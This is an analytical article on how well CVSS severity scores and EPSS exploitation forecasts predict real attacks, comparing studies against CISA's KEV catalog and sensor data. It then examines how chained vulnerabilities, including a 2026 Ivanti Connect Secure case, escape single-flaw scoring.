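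New versions have also come out less often than FIRST planned. On its questions page, FIRST promises a retrained model at least twice a year, but every daily file that Martinuz and Ceravolo kept from late March 2025 to the end of April 2026 has the same model identifier. Version 3 was in use for two years, and Empirical Security says its accuracy fell slightly in that time.

### The version 5 result

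Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that on May 4, 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on the same data. That is the 23% improvement the company announced. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

Jacobs and colleagues evaluated version 3 of EPSS using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for efficiency, and recall for coverage. The area is approximately the average of the efficiency measured at each exploited flaw in a list of all the CVEs, sorted from highest score to lowest. For example, if a list has ten flaws and attackers exploit the first and fourth, efficiency is 1 out of 1 at the first and 2 out of 4 at the fourth, so the average is 0.75.

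A random ordering has an efficiency of about the base rate at every point. The figure of 0.025 therefore implies that about 2.5% of CVEs had exploitation activity, or roughly 8,000 of the 318,000 that the model scores. Both versions are far better than chance, and version 5 is clearly better than version 4 on this data.

The comparison is one result from one date, and it comes from the company that built the model. Exploitation comes in bursts, so the gap between the versions could be wider or narrower in another month. A single comparison gives no margin of error and can't show how quickly version 5 will lose accuracy as attackers change their habits. The test period presumably ended around May 4, because the announcement on May 13 came too soon for a full 30 days of outcomes after that date.

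The test also covers every published CVE, including flaws that are many years old. A triage team mostly needs to rank recent flaws, which have less information available, and a model could do well on the whole catalog but much worse on this month's additions. The outcomes presumably come from the same sensors as the training data, so attacks that the sensors can't detect wouldn't lower the model's score.

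Version 3 scored higher, at 0.779, in its own test. This doesn't show that EPSS has got worse, because the two results aren't comparable. Version 4 changed what counts as exploitation, and the base rate fell from about 4% in the version 3 test to 2.5% in the later one. A lower base rate makes a high score harder to reach.

Empirical Security's *Latest version of the industry’s leading exploitation prediction model* (2026) says the company trained version 5 partly with "the Mythos crisis in mind", a reference to the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed security teams in April. The changes it describes are general improvements that would help against any attacker.

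### Objections to EPSS

Jonathan Spring, a critic of the CVSS formula who has been a member of the EPSS group from the start, set out his doubts about EPSS version 2 in a post for CERT/CC (2022). He approved of the mathematics, since EPSS produces real probabilities, but he thought few users understood which event the probabilities described. In practice, he wrote, a score was the chance that an intrusion detection signature would go off on the network of an AlienVault or Fortinet customer. Only about 10% of CVEs had a signature, so the sensors could not have recorded exploitation of the other 90%.

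Jacobs and colleagues largely accept this. Their sensors are mostly at the edge of corporate networks, poorly placed to detect attacks on industrial equipment, medical devices or cars. According to the 2019 paper, a single signature also often covers a whole class of some common web application flaws, so a detection can't be matched to a particular CVE. Spring noticed that EPSS tended to give low scores to known exploited flaws in internet-connected devices.

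Version 4's detections on individual machines should have reduced this blind spot. Outsiders can't measure by how much, because FIRST doesn't release the training data, the model or the code. FIRST says several commercial partners share their data on condition that it stays private. Koscinski and colleagues point out that the general method and the results are public. But according to Spring, even most members of the EPSS group had no access to the code or data, and the group had no formal oversight of the model.

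Secrecy matters less for a forecast than for some other kinds of model, because anyone can save today's scores and check them against later events, as independent researchers have done. But it prevents users from finding out why a particular score is wrong or whether the sensors cover networks like their own.

Spring also warned that the data were donated, and that the service could end if a few contributors stopped giving data or began to charge for it. The data supply looks more secure now. Version 3 had four sources. F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, has since joined as a data partner, and Empirical Security has committed long-term support. But the public scores now depend on one company, Empirical Security, which also sells hourly updates, and FIRST doesn't necessarily control how the scores it publishes are made.

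EPSS has no information about the user's own network. FIRST agrees, and says EPSS isn't a complete picture of risk. Spring guessed that the sensors mostly protected midsize, English-speaking offices in North America, and thought EPSS might do worse than random selection in a very different environment. He advised organizations to check how often it misses flaws that matter to them. Few small organizations have the records to do that, and Spring thought they would do better to improve their inventory of machines first.

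CERT/CC has since become more open to EPSS. Its *EPSS → SSVC Intro* calls EPSS a potentially valuable input and shows ways to use it in SSVC, CERT/CC's own decision tree.

### Estimating past exploitation

EPSS forecasts exploitation over the next 30 days, but defenders also want to know whether attackers have already exploited a flaw, and KEV is incomplete. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), which NIST published in May, proposes a way to estimate the chance of past exploitation from old EPSS scores. Spring had moved to CISA by then.

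Their metric, LEV, divides a flaw's history into 30-day windows and takes the EPSS score from the first day of each. One minus the score is the chance that nobody exploited the flaw in that window. Multiplying those chances together gives the probability that nobody ever did, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that somebody did:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a flaw scored 10% at the start of the first window and 20% at the start of the second. The chance that it was exploited in neither window is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so LEV is 0.28. If the second window is only half over, its score is halved to 10%, and LEV is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

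Small probabilities add up over time. One flaw in a WordPress plugin scored at most 16% in each of its 20 windows, but its LEV was 0.70.

Mell and Spring use "≥" because they consider the result a lower bound. They argue that EPSS scores are too low because EPSS ignores past exploitation, and a flaw that attackers have already used is more likely to be used again. But the multiplication requires the probability for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, and EPSS scores are probably too high for those flaws, because the model learns from flaws with similar features, some of which are already under attack.

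Suppose 100 flaws have the scores in the two-window example and both forecasts are right, so attackers exploit 10 flaws in the first window and 20 in the second. If the first 10 are among the 20, attackers have exploited 20 flaws in all, but the formula predicts 28. Mell and Spring list a wrong assumption of independence as a possible source of error.

Mell and Spring's own results suggest that the formula may overestimate exploitation. It implied that attackers had exploited 14.6% of all CVEs, while EPSS's sensors had recorded exploitation of 6.4% up to 2022. The two figures cover different periods, and Mell and Spring say that the older EPSS versions add error. For CVEs published since version 3 began, the formula gave 1.5%.

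LEV can't replace a list of known exploited flaws either. Fewer than 60% of the flaws in KEV had a LEV above 0.1. Attackers exploit many flaws that looked unlikely to be exploited, because there are so many of them. Mell and Spring suggest using LEV to look for gaps in KEV, and propose a combined score that is 1 for flaws in KEV and otherwise the higher of the flaw's EPSS score and its LEV.

Mell and Spring also state that the metric's margin of error is unknown, because measuring it requires private data on which flaws attackers exploited and when. NIST asked companies to supply such data. The metric appears to have remained a proposal. Mell had left NIST by the time the paper came out, and in February 2026 NIST still stated in its record of the work that industry's help was needed to measure performance.

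## How well the scores have forecast real exploitation

Since at least 2013, researchers have checked whether scores rank flaws usefully by comparing the rankings with what attackers did afterwards. The results look contradictory. In one test, EPSS identifies about three-quarters of the exploited flaws for an eighth of the work that CVSS requires. In another, a common EPSS threshold misses nearly four in five exploited flaws. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the tests define exploitation and which day's scores they use.

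### How far a severity cutoff improves on chance

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, compared the 49,599 flaws then in the NVD with Symantec's public records of attacks that its security products had detected. The records covered 1,277 flaws, of which 21% had a CVSS score below 6 and 52% had a score below 9.

A cutoff at 6 would have selected 56% of the database and 79% of the exploited flaws. A random selection of the same size would have included about 56% of the exploited flaws, so the cutoff was only 1.4 times better than chance. A cutoff at 9 would have selected 14% of the database and 48% of the exploited flaws. That is 3.4 times better than chance, but it would have missed more than half of the exploited flaws.

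Raw comparisons like these can mislead, because a flaw in old or rare software might be under attack without Symantec noticing. Allodi and Massacci therefore also ran a case-control study. They sampled flaws from the databases to match the technical characteristics of the exploited flaws, then checked how well the score still predicted exploitation. Acting on CVSS alone was expected to reduce risk by about 3%, compared with as much as 60% when they also considered whether exploit code was public or for sale on the black market. Of the 114 flaws they found in exploit kits, which are packages of attack tools that criminals sell, 76% also appeared in Symantec's records.

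EPSS's developers have since run larger comparisons. Besides coverage and efficiency, they measure effort, the share of all flaws that a rule selects. In its post on version 4, Empirical Security checked about 239,000 CVEs with a CVSS score for exploitation activity in the following 30 days. A CVSS cutoff of 7.0 covered 74.6% of the exploited flaws at an effort of 50.7%. With an EPSS threshold set to give roughly the same coverage, the effort was 6%.

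Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), produced with FIRST, compared the scores at the same level of effort. When each score selected about 21% of all flaws, EPSS covered 93% of the exploited ones and CVSS covered 37%. That is about 4.4 times the coverage expected from random selection for EPSS and 1.8 times for CVSS.

| Test | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency | Times better than chance |
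|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allodi and Massacci | CVSS 6 or more | 56% | 79% | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| Allodi and Massacci | CVSS 9 or more | 14% | 48% | 8.7% | 3.4 |
| Empirical Security | CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Empirical Security | EPSS, similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% | about 12 |
| Cyentia Institute | CVSS, top 21% | 21% | 37% | 7% | 1.8 |
| Cyentia Institute | EPSS, top 21% | 21% | 93% | 16% | 4.4 |

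The multiples for rules that select different shares of flaws aren't directly comparable, since a rule that selects half of all flaws can't do more than twice as well as chance. But the results for CVSS are consistent across 12 years, two versions of the standard and two sources of attack data. A cutoff at 6 or 7 does about one and a half times as well as choosing at random.

Cyentia's study also gives a higher efficiency for the 7.0 cutoff, 10% at 63% coverage. The difference probably comes from the time window. About 6% of all published CVEs had shown exploitation activity at some time, but the direct comparisons of CVSS and EPSS seem to count only activity in the next 30 days, which is rarer.

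The results for EPSS call for more caution. Cyentia, which built the model at the time, also tested it, using data from the same sensors that had supplied its training data. Like the version 5 test, this one covers the whole catalog, and most of the attacks in it are on older flaws. Of 8.6 million daily observations of exploitation, about 6% concerned flaws less than a year old, and 38% concerned flaws that had been public for more than ten years. Most of the flaws exploited in a given month had been exploited before, whereas a triage team mostly has to judge new flaws.

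### Scores as they stood on day 30

Martinuz and Ceravolo's test is much closer to that task. They took the CVEs published between March 17 and December 31, 2025, and reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores a defender would have seen 30 days after each CVE's publication. They removed flaws already in KEV by that day, since those needed no forecast. Then they ranked the rest separately by CVSS and EPSS, and counted how many of the top 5% of each list entered KEV in the following 180 days. They repeated the test for the first quarter of 2026.

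| | Published March 17 to December 31, 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to rank | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list (5%) | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later entered KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS, depending on ties | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

For the 2025 flaws, the EPSS list caught about three times as many of the 40 that reached KEV as the CVSS list did. A random 5% of the flaws would have included two of the 40 on average, so EPSS caught eight times as many as a random selection would, and CVSS two and a half times as many. Both lists were inefficient, since a team would have had to examine 120 flaws on the EPSS list, or 384 on the CVSS list, for each one that reached KEV.

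More than half of the 40 later KEV entries were on neither list, and longer lists would have helped only a little. At twice the length, the EPSS list included 20 of the entries and the CVSS list included 9. At a fifth of the length, the EPSS list included 8 and the CVSS list included 5.

By day 30, 92 of the 2025 flaws were already in KEV, and only 40 more entered it during the next 180 days. The test therefore leaves out about 70% of the KEV listings in the period, including the flaws that attackers exploited soonest. Martinuz and Ceravolo also ran it with the scores from day 7, which brings back 22 of the early listings. EPSS still caught more overall, 23 of 60 against 14 for CVSS, but each score caught 10 of the 22 flaws that entered KEV between one week and one month after publication.

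The CVSS result also depended heavily on scores from organizations other than NIST. When Martinuz and Ceravolo disabled those scores, CVSS caught one flaw in the 2025 group and none in the 2026 group. This filter was harsh because they didn't look for NIST scores to use instead, but the result suggests that severity queues now depend heavily on vendors' own ratings.

### What a tie does to the count

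CVSS has a range of possible results because many flaws tie at 9.8. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored higher, and three of them later entered KEV. That left 1,678 places for the 3,743 tied flaws, six of which later entered KEV.

Giving the places to the flaws published earliest caught two of the six, for a total of five. The best possible choice would have caught all six, for a total of nine, and the worst would have caught none, for a total of three. A random draw would have averaged 5.7. EPSS caught 16, far more than even the best choice, so the 2025 result doesn't depend on the tiebreaker.

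In early 2026, CVSS caught four flaws that later entered KEV and EPSS caught three, but CVSS's lead depended on how ties were broken. One of its four scored above 9.8. The other three were among 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8, four of which later entered KEV. There was room for only 41% of the tied flaws, and the tiebreaker favored those published early in the quarter, which happened to include three of the four. A random draw would have given CVSS an average total of 2.6, slightly below EPSS's three.

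A team could avoid choosing among the flaws tied at 9.8 by including them all, but its 2025 list would have grown from 1,919 flaws to 3,984. EPSS hardly has this problem because its scores are much more finely graded. Only seven flaws were tied at the cutoff for its 2025 list.

### Why eleven flaws can't show a trend

The numbers in the two columns are far too small to show that EPSS is losing its advantage, or that a change in attackers' habits in 2026 is the cause. In early 2026, the coverage of the two scores differs by one flaw, and each flaw accounts for nine percentage points.

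If EPSS still had the 40% coverage it achieved on the 2025 flaws, it would catch three or fewer out of 11 about 30% of the time by chance alone. So the 2026 result is quite compatible with no change in coverage, but also with a large decline.

Another way to compare the scores is to look only at the flaws that one of them caught and the other missed. In the 2025 group there were 17 of these, 14 for EPSS and 3 for CVSS. If each had been a coin toss, a split that lopsided would come up about 1% of the time. In early 2026 there were three, two for CVSS and one for EPSS, and three coin tosses always split at least two to one. (The coin-toss calculation assumes that the flaws are independent. Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided formal tests because they may not be.)

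The newest flaws in the test were published in March 2026, and EPSS version 5 came out in June. The study therefore can't show how well either score has performed during the surge of CVEs since then, or whether the new version is better at this task.

### Two scores, two different lists

The CVSS and EPSS lists for 2025 shared 268 flaws, or 14% of each list. Two organizations with the same software and number of staff would have spent most of their time on different flaws if one sorted by severity and the other by probability of exploitation.

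Koscinski and colleagues found the same thing with four systems. They scored 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly security releases of April to July 2024 with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, an academic score that uses a flaw's description and the product's history to estimate whether attackers will exploit it. (Microsoft uses the same name for a different rating.) Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems. That is about ten times the overlap expected from four random lists of 100, but only 5% of each list. The five may overstate the agreement, because they extended a list when flaws were tied at the cutoff, and longer lists overlap more.

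Hellsten and colleagues report that CVSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index put too many flaws in their high-priority categories in that study, while EPSS put very few there. They also cite a larger study by Tan and colleagues, who compared about 132,000 CVSS-scored flaws with 270,000 EPSS records and found no clear correlation between severity and the chance of exploitation. When Tan and colleagues followed EPSS scores for 360 days, medium-severity flaws, which a severity cutoff puts at the back of the queue, had the highest proportion of increases.

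Because agreement between the scores is low, the choice of score largely determines which flaws an organization fixes. Low agreement doesn't show which system is right, since CVSS rates the damage a flaw could do and EPSS forecasts attacks, and the two could disagree even if both were perfect.

### Starting from the flaws that attackers used

Several studies take flaws from KEV and look up the EPSS scores they had on or before the day they were listed. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% had ever exceeded 0.5 before CISA listed them, and Hellsten and colleagues found that more than 22% had no EPSS score beforehand. Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation, while CVSS tended to give high scores to the flaws that attackers later used.

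An EPSS score of 0.5 is a strict standard because only a tiny share of flaws ever reach it, so a flaw could be in the top few percent of the catalog and still fall short. A high CVSS score is an easy standard because around half of all flaws have one, so we would expect most exploited flaws to have one too. A study that starts from exploited flaws can measure coverage but not efficiency, because it includes none of the flaws that attackers ignored.

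Sergey Gordeychik, who heads the Russian security company CyberOK, compared EPSS scores with known exploitation in a Russian-language analysis, *Гадание на взломах. Предсказательная сила EPSS* ("Fortune-Telling by Break-Ins: The Predictive Power of EPSS"). CISA added 245 flaws to KEV in 2025, and Gordeychik could find an EPSS score on the day of listing for 203 of them. He counted how many of those scored above three common thresholds, and how many of the 37,907 CVEs of 2025 would have met the same thresholds on December 29.

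| EPSS threshold | KEV additions caught, out of 245 | Coverage | CVEs of 2025 to fix | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 132 | 53.9% | 8,663 | 22.9% |
| 1% | 78 | 31.8% | 1,078 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 55 | 22.4% | 360 | 0.95% |

These counts are more reliable than the text around them. In the English version, SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025), Gordeychik writes that a 1% threshold catches about a third of the exploited flaws and a 10% threshold about a fifth, which agrees with the table. A few lines later, the post describes the 10% threshold as a choice to miss half of KEV, although by its own count it misses 78%. The Russian version repeats this error and adds that a 0.1% threshold misses almost nothing, although it misses 46%.

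In a companion paper, *Prediction Meets Patch Queues*, Gordeychik applied EPSS thresholds to the same KEV additions for a team that can fix only a limited number of flaws at a time. In *UPS Meets Patch Queues*, Gordeychik (2026) describes the result as "systematic limits" when measured against KEV.

The counts look like a poor result for EPSS, and Gordeychik presents them that way. But they are very close to those of Martinuz and Ceravolo, who are usually read as favorable to EPSS. Here are both sets in order of effort:

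| Effort | Coverage of KEV listings | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | 22% | Gordeychik, threshold of 10% |
| 1% | 20% | Martinuz and Ceravolo, top 1% |
| 2.8% | 32% | Gordeychik, threshold of 1% |
| 5% | 40% | Martinuz and Ceravolo, top 5% |
| 10% | 50% | Martinuz and Ceravolo, top 10% |
| 22.9% | 54% | Gordeychik, threshold of 0.1% |

The match is partly coincidence. The 2025 KEV additions include flaws from earlier years, while Gordeychik's effort figures cover only 2025 CVEs. He also used the scores from the day of listing, when attacks had already begun, and counted a missing score as a miss. Still, two quite different methods give roughly the same result. EPSS finds a fifth of future KEV entries with almost no work and about half with a lot of work, but it doesn't distinguish the rest from other vulnerabilities.

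### Scores that rise after the event

EPSS scores change daily, so a test has to specify which day's score it uses. Gordeychik gives two examples. CVE-2025-0108 had a score of 0.00043 on the day CISA listed it and later reached 0.94. CVE-2025-30066 went from 0.00036 to 0.876. Anyone who looked up these flaws afterwards would conclude that EPSS had rated both as near-certain targets, although both scores were close to the bottom of the scale when defenders needed the warning.

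Testing today's EPSS scores against last year's attacks makes EPSS look much better than it was at forecasting them. A dashboard showing that a large share of KEV flaws have high EPSS scores has the same problem.

Netzer (2026), in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, compared how EPSS scores moved before and after listing for 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to KEV between October 2025 and March 2026. The median movement was 121 times larger after the listing than before it. All 22 scores jumped on the second day after the listing, and 89% of the movement after listing came within three days. Only one flaw's score, for Hewlett Packard Enterprise's OneView software, rose strongly beforehand. That flaw already had public exploit code and wide press coverage.

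The jump on the second day is probably a response to the KEV listing rather than evidence about attackers. A listing was one of the model's inputs in version 3, and if it still is, adding a vulnerability to KEV raises its score directly. This is expected if the model works as its developers describe, but it is a problem for teams that wait for the score to cross a threshold before they act, because they will often be waiting for CISA to list the vulnerability.

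Netzer's exact figures deserve less weight, partly because Netzer works for Nucleus, which sells a service that combines exploitation signals and competes with a plain EPSS feed. The article also doesn't explain how Nucleus chose the 22 flaws from the 122. The multiple of 121 is less dramatic than it sounds, because most new flaws have scores near zero that barely change, and dividing by a number close to zero produces a large result.

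EPSS sometimes gives an early warning. In *UPS Meets Patch Queues*, Gordeychik tested whether an alert triggered when the EPSS value reached 0.30 came before strong public evidence, such as a KEV listing, had made the flaw urgent. It did for 19% of 308 flaws, by a median of 21 days, but only about 12% of the alerts concerned one of those flaws. Three weeks is enough time to patch most systems, so the rule would give some benefit to a team that can handle about seven false alarms for each correct one. The team would still get no early warning of about four-fifths of the urgent flaws.

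### Two records of exploitation

EPSS does very well in its developers' tests but only moderately in the KEV tests, largely because the developers count any exploitation attempt that a sensor recorded, while the KEV tests count only flaws listed in KEV.

These records overlap little. When the Cyentia Institute compared them in 2024, the sensors had never detected activity for 412 of the 1,117 flaws in KEV, more than a third. Empirical Security's *The KEV Paradox* reports that KEV includes about 8.7% of the roughly 17,000 CVEs with evidence of exploitation.

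Sensors are best at catching indiscriminate attacks. A program that tries an old exploit on every internet address will eventually reach a honeypot, and will do so repeatedly, while a group that uses a flaw against a dozen chosen companies may never touch one. EPSS is trained on sensor data, so it is good at forecasting the kind of attack that sensors detect. A flaw that a handful of sensors detected once also counts as exploited, just like one that attackers try on every network. Using reports from more than 100,000 organizations, Cyentia found that half of all exploited CVEs never reached more than 0.02% of the organizations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one in ten.

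KEV is better at recording confirmed intrusions, but someone has to notice the intrusion and report it to CISA. According to Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*, a third of KEV entries are rated Critical, compared with 15% of all CVEs. That could mean attackers prefer severe flaws, or that people investigate and report attacks on severe flaws more readily. If the second explanation accounts for much of the difference, tests against KEV make CVSS look more accurate than it is, as tests against sensor data do for EPSS.

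The date of first exploitation is uncertain too, because a KEV listing can come well after the first attack. For 196 flaws that CISA and VulnCheck both listed in 2025, Gordeychik found that VulnCheck's listing was earlier by a median of about two days, with some much longer gaps. A score from before the KEV listing may therefore have been produced after attacks had begun and people were writing about them. This makes the weak results for EPSS on the day of listing a little worse than they look, because the model had more information than it would have had before the first attack.

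Both records are imperfect substitutes for a true list of exploited flaws, which nobody has. An organization that mainly fears automated attacks on its public-facing machines should probably care more about the sensor results. One that expects a skilled group to single it out should care more about KEV and expect less from EPSS. Both should be wary of any claim that a score predicts exploitation unless the claim includes a definition of exploitation and the date of the scores.

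### A flaw that scored one in 2,400

The MongoDB flaw CVE-2025-14847, which scores 7.5 under CVSS, had an EPSS score of 0.00041, or about one chance in 2,400, on the day CISA confirmed that attackers were using it and added it to KEV. Gordeychik notes that it ranked lower than about 88% of all scored flaws. It fell short of all three of his thresholds, including the one that selects almost a quarter of the year's CVEs.

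A severity cutoff of 7.0 would have selected this vulnerability, along with about half of the catalog. A team that could handle only the top 5% by CVSS would not have reached it, because the cutoff for that group fell among flaws scored 9.8. The vulnerability became public in December 2025 and entered KEV before the end of that month, so a test that starts 30 days after publication excludes it. The best evidence about the scores largely omits exploitation this rapid.

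One such case doesn't prove that EPSS was wrong. The low score was reasonable for flaws of this kind, even though it was a poor guide to this one. By Gordeychik's figures, 29,244 of the 2025 CVEs scored below 0.1% at the end of the year. If their average chance of exploitation were 0.04%, a perfectly calibrated model would still predict exploitation activity for about 12 of them in the next 30 days.

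But the number of misses matters more to a defender than whether the forecast was reasonable. Of the 203 KEV additions that had a score on the day of listing, 71 scored below 0.1%. Gordeychik suggests that attacks on such flaws may be targeted, confined to a niche, or produce too little activity to show up in the data that EPSS relies on. A low EPSS score is a good reason to fix other flaws first, but not to leave the flaw unfixed forever. The KEV listing moved the MongoDB flaw to the front of the queue, and by then attackers were already exploiting it.

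## What a chain of vulnerabilities does to single-flaw scores

The tests of CVSS and EPSS against real attacks count exploited flaws one at a time, but attackers often need more than one to get what they want. In a chain, they exploit flaws in sequence, and each flaw, or link, makes the next possible or more harmful. A link may score low because it does little damage by itself, even if the whole chain gives an attacker complete control of a system.

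### What counts as a chain

The links in a chain depend on one another. If a server has one flaw that lets outsiders crash it and another that lets them read its logs, an attacker might use both, but they don't form a chain because neither helps the attacker exploit the other. Attackers can exploit two flaws in the same product without chaining them. CyberScoop reported on two flaws in Ivanti's software for managing company phones, CVE-2026-1281 and CVE-2026-1340. The security firm watchTowr said attackers had exploited both, while Ivanti said nobody had chained them.

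A vulnerability chain usually doesn't include what an intruder does after taking over a machine. Intruders often move through a network with stolen passwords, which requires no further vulnerability, and a patch doesn't cancel a stolen password. Some security companies use "chain" more loosely. Edgescan's *How does vulnerability chaining work* gives the example of a default password, then a flaw that lets the attacker run code, then weak login checks inside the network. Only the code-execution flaw would normally have a CVE and a score.

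### FIRST's method for scoring a chain

Nearly all published CVSS scores do not account for chains. FIRST does give optional advice on scoring a chain in its user guide for version 3.1, and it kept that advice in the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023).

The method applies when an attacker can exploit one flaw only after meeting some condition, such as exploiting another flaw. The analyst combines the least restrictive answers to the questions about difficulty with the most damaging answers to those about harm.

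In FIRST's example, vulnerability A gives complete control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. Vulnerability B lets an outsider run code on the machine over the network, with limited effects, if a user there does something first. FIRST gives only the vectors, but the version 3.1 formula turns them into scores:

| | Attacker's position | Account needed | Victim's help needed | Damage | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
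|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the machine | Ordinary | No | High on all three counts | 1.835 | 5.873 | 7.8 |
| B | Anywhere on the network | None | Yes | Low on all three counts | 2.835 | 3.373 | 6.3 |
| B, then A | Anywhere on the network | None | Yes | High on all three counts | 2.835 | 5.873 | 8.8 |

Exploiting B gives the attacker the access that A requires, so the attacker no longer needs an account. The chain therefore has B's exploitability and A's impact, and its score is 2.835 + 5.873 = 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8.

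With a cutoff of 7.0, a team would fix A early and leave B for later, and fixing A would be enough to prevent the full takeover. But suppose A only let an ordinary user read all the data on the machine, which would lower its score to 5.5. The chain would combine B's exploitability and its Low ratings for integrity and availability with A's High loss of confidentiality, for a score of 7.6. The chain would then be above the cutoff even though A and B would each be below it.

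FIRST asks the analyst to name each flaw in a chain and list the individual scores next to the chain's score, for instance in a disclosure notice. An analyst who doesn't want to help attackers can mention only the general types of flaw that are often chained together.

### Why published scores leave chains out

Databases and scanners attach scores to CVEs, and each CVE identifies one flaw. A chain of flaws has no identifier, so a database has no obvious place to put the chain's score.

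A vector also doesn't contain enough information to show which flaws connect. The vector for B records limited damage to secrecy, correctness and availability. A flaw that let an outsider read and alter a few records and slow the service down a little could have the same vector but be useless for reaching A. FIRST's example works only because it describes B as letting the attacker run code. A program that reads only vectors can't tell the two flaws apart, so somebody has to read the descriptions and know the product.

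Scoring chains takes a lot of work, because a network with 100 open flaws has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three, and very few of them would form a working chain. Applying FIRST's method to every pair without checking whether the flaws connect would make triage worse, because nearly everything would end up above the cutoff. Any flaw that an outsider can reach over the network without a login scores at least 7.5 when paired with any flaw that gives complete control.

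Some tools look for chains. Edgescan, for example, has an AI feature that searches the confirmed findings on a single machine for sequences that could plausibly work. This search is closer to FIRST's intention than a severity score is, but it would miss a chain that spans two machines.

EPSS doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't estimate the chance that attackers will exploit two flaws together. Users can combine EPSS probabilities to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one flaw in a group, but a chain requires all of its links. Suppose one link has a 5% chance of exploitation and another has a 2% chance. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.1%. But an attacker with a working chain uses all the links together, so the chance could be as high as 2%.

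EPSS may also score a chained flaw too low if attackers use it only after getting into a machine, because many of EPSS's sensors are at the edge of corporate networks.

### Chains before AI

People were chaining flaws long before AI models could. FIRST's 2019 guide describes chaining as something analysts need to deal with, and CISA's KEV catalog contains many flaws that would be of little use as the first step of an attack.

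Beardsley filtered entries in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog for the security company runZero and found that only 32% would give an outsider immediate entry. Attackers had used the other 1,005 too, so they evidently have uses for flaws that don't provide entry by themselves. Some of these flaws increase the access of an attacker who is already inside. Analysts had matched 424 of the KEV entries to a standard catalog of attack techniques, and Beardsley counts 40 matches to the technique of exploiting a flaw to gain higher privileges.

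The 1,005 entries are not a count of links in chains, however. They include browser flaws that work when a victim visits a malicious page, 24 flaws that can only knock a system offline, and the MongoDB flaw that scores 7.5, which any outsider can exploit on its own but which fails the filter because it doesn't let the attacker alter anything. An attacker who needs an account to exploit a flaw may have stolen a password instead of exploiting another flaw. The flaws that do give immediate entry can also be links, since an attacker may need another flaw to gain more control.

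Two of the last twelve flaws that CISA added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in 2025 are rated Medium. One, in a SonicWall product, works only for an attacker who already has administrator rights, and its vector gives a score of 6.6. The other, in file-sharing software from Gladinet, has a vector that gives 4.0 because the only damage it records is a limited loss of confidentiality. Beardsley doesn't say how attackers used them, but neither flaw would be worth much without some other step before or after it.

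CISA sometimes mentions such a dependency in its description of a flaw. Its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* has included a 2021 flaw in USAHERDS, software for animal health officials, since December 2024. To exploit it, an attacker must first get a secret key "via a separate vulnerability or other channel".

### Three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure

Ivanti Connect Secure is a VPN gateway, a device that lets staff connect to a company's internal network from the internet. On October 5, 2026, the security company Volexity began investigating suspicious activity at a customer and traced it to one of these devices, which was fully patched. *A Series of Unauthenticated Events* (Adair, 2026) reports that a group Volexity tracks as UTA0576 had been exploiting three previously unknown flaws since October 3. Together, the flaws let the group take complete control of the device without an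 account. The group then took credentials stored there and used them to search the company's directory for administrators' passwords and disk recovery keys.

The chain ended when the group gained control of the device, and the later steps relied on the credentials. The scores in the table come from Alum (2026), *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2026-111357*, except the 7.0, which comes from the NVD.

| Flaw | What it allows | Score | Added to KEV |
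|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-104935 | An outsider gets in without an account | 8.6 | October 13 |
| CVE-2026-118527 | A logged-in user can put a file on the device | 4.3 | October 30 |
| CVE-2026-111357 | A user with limited access gains complete control | 8.8 or 7.0 | October 30 |

CVE-2026-111357 has two scores because MITRE and Ivanti rated it differently. According to FORSMILE's *【緊急】Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2026-111357* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology blog, MITRE rated the complexity High and scored the flaw 7.0. Ivanti rated the complexity Low and the Scope Changed, which raises the score to 8.8.

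The score of 4.3 is reasonable for CVE-2026-118527 alone, because the attacker needs an account and putting a file on the device does little harm by itself. In the actual attack, though, CVE-2026-104935 removed the need for an account and CVE-2026-111357 made the harm much greater. If the entry flaw needs no special conditions and no help from a victim, which fits the published descriptions, FIRST's method gives the chain a score of 9.8, based on an exploitability of 3.887 and an impact of 5.873.

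For several weeks, defenders could hardly have ranked the 4.3 flaw. On October 13, Volexity listed three flaws but only one CVE, which covered both the entry flaw and the file flaw. The file flaw later received its own identifier, but on November 3, four days after CISA had listed it as exploited, FORSMILE could not find it in the NVD or on the CVE program's site. A severity queue built from NVD data would have contained only two of the three flaws in the chain.

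Ivanti's October 13 update closed the entry flaw. The patches for the other two came on October 29, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-111357* (2026), a page on a vulnerability-tracking site. Early press reports suggested that the October 13 update had fixed two of the three flaws, but Alum points out that the later version guidance lists the October 13 releases as still exposed to both remaining flaws.

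### Is breaking one link enough?

Someone could defend the severity cutoff like this:

1. An attacker needs every link in a chain.
2. A severity queue fixes the high-scoring links first.
3. Fixing any one link stops the chain.

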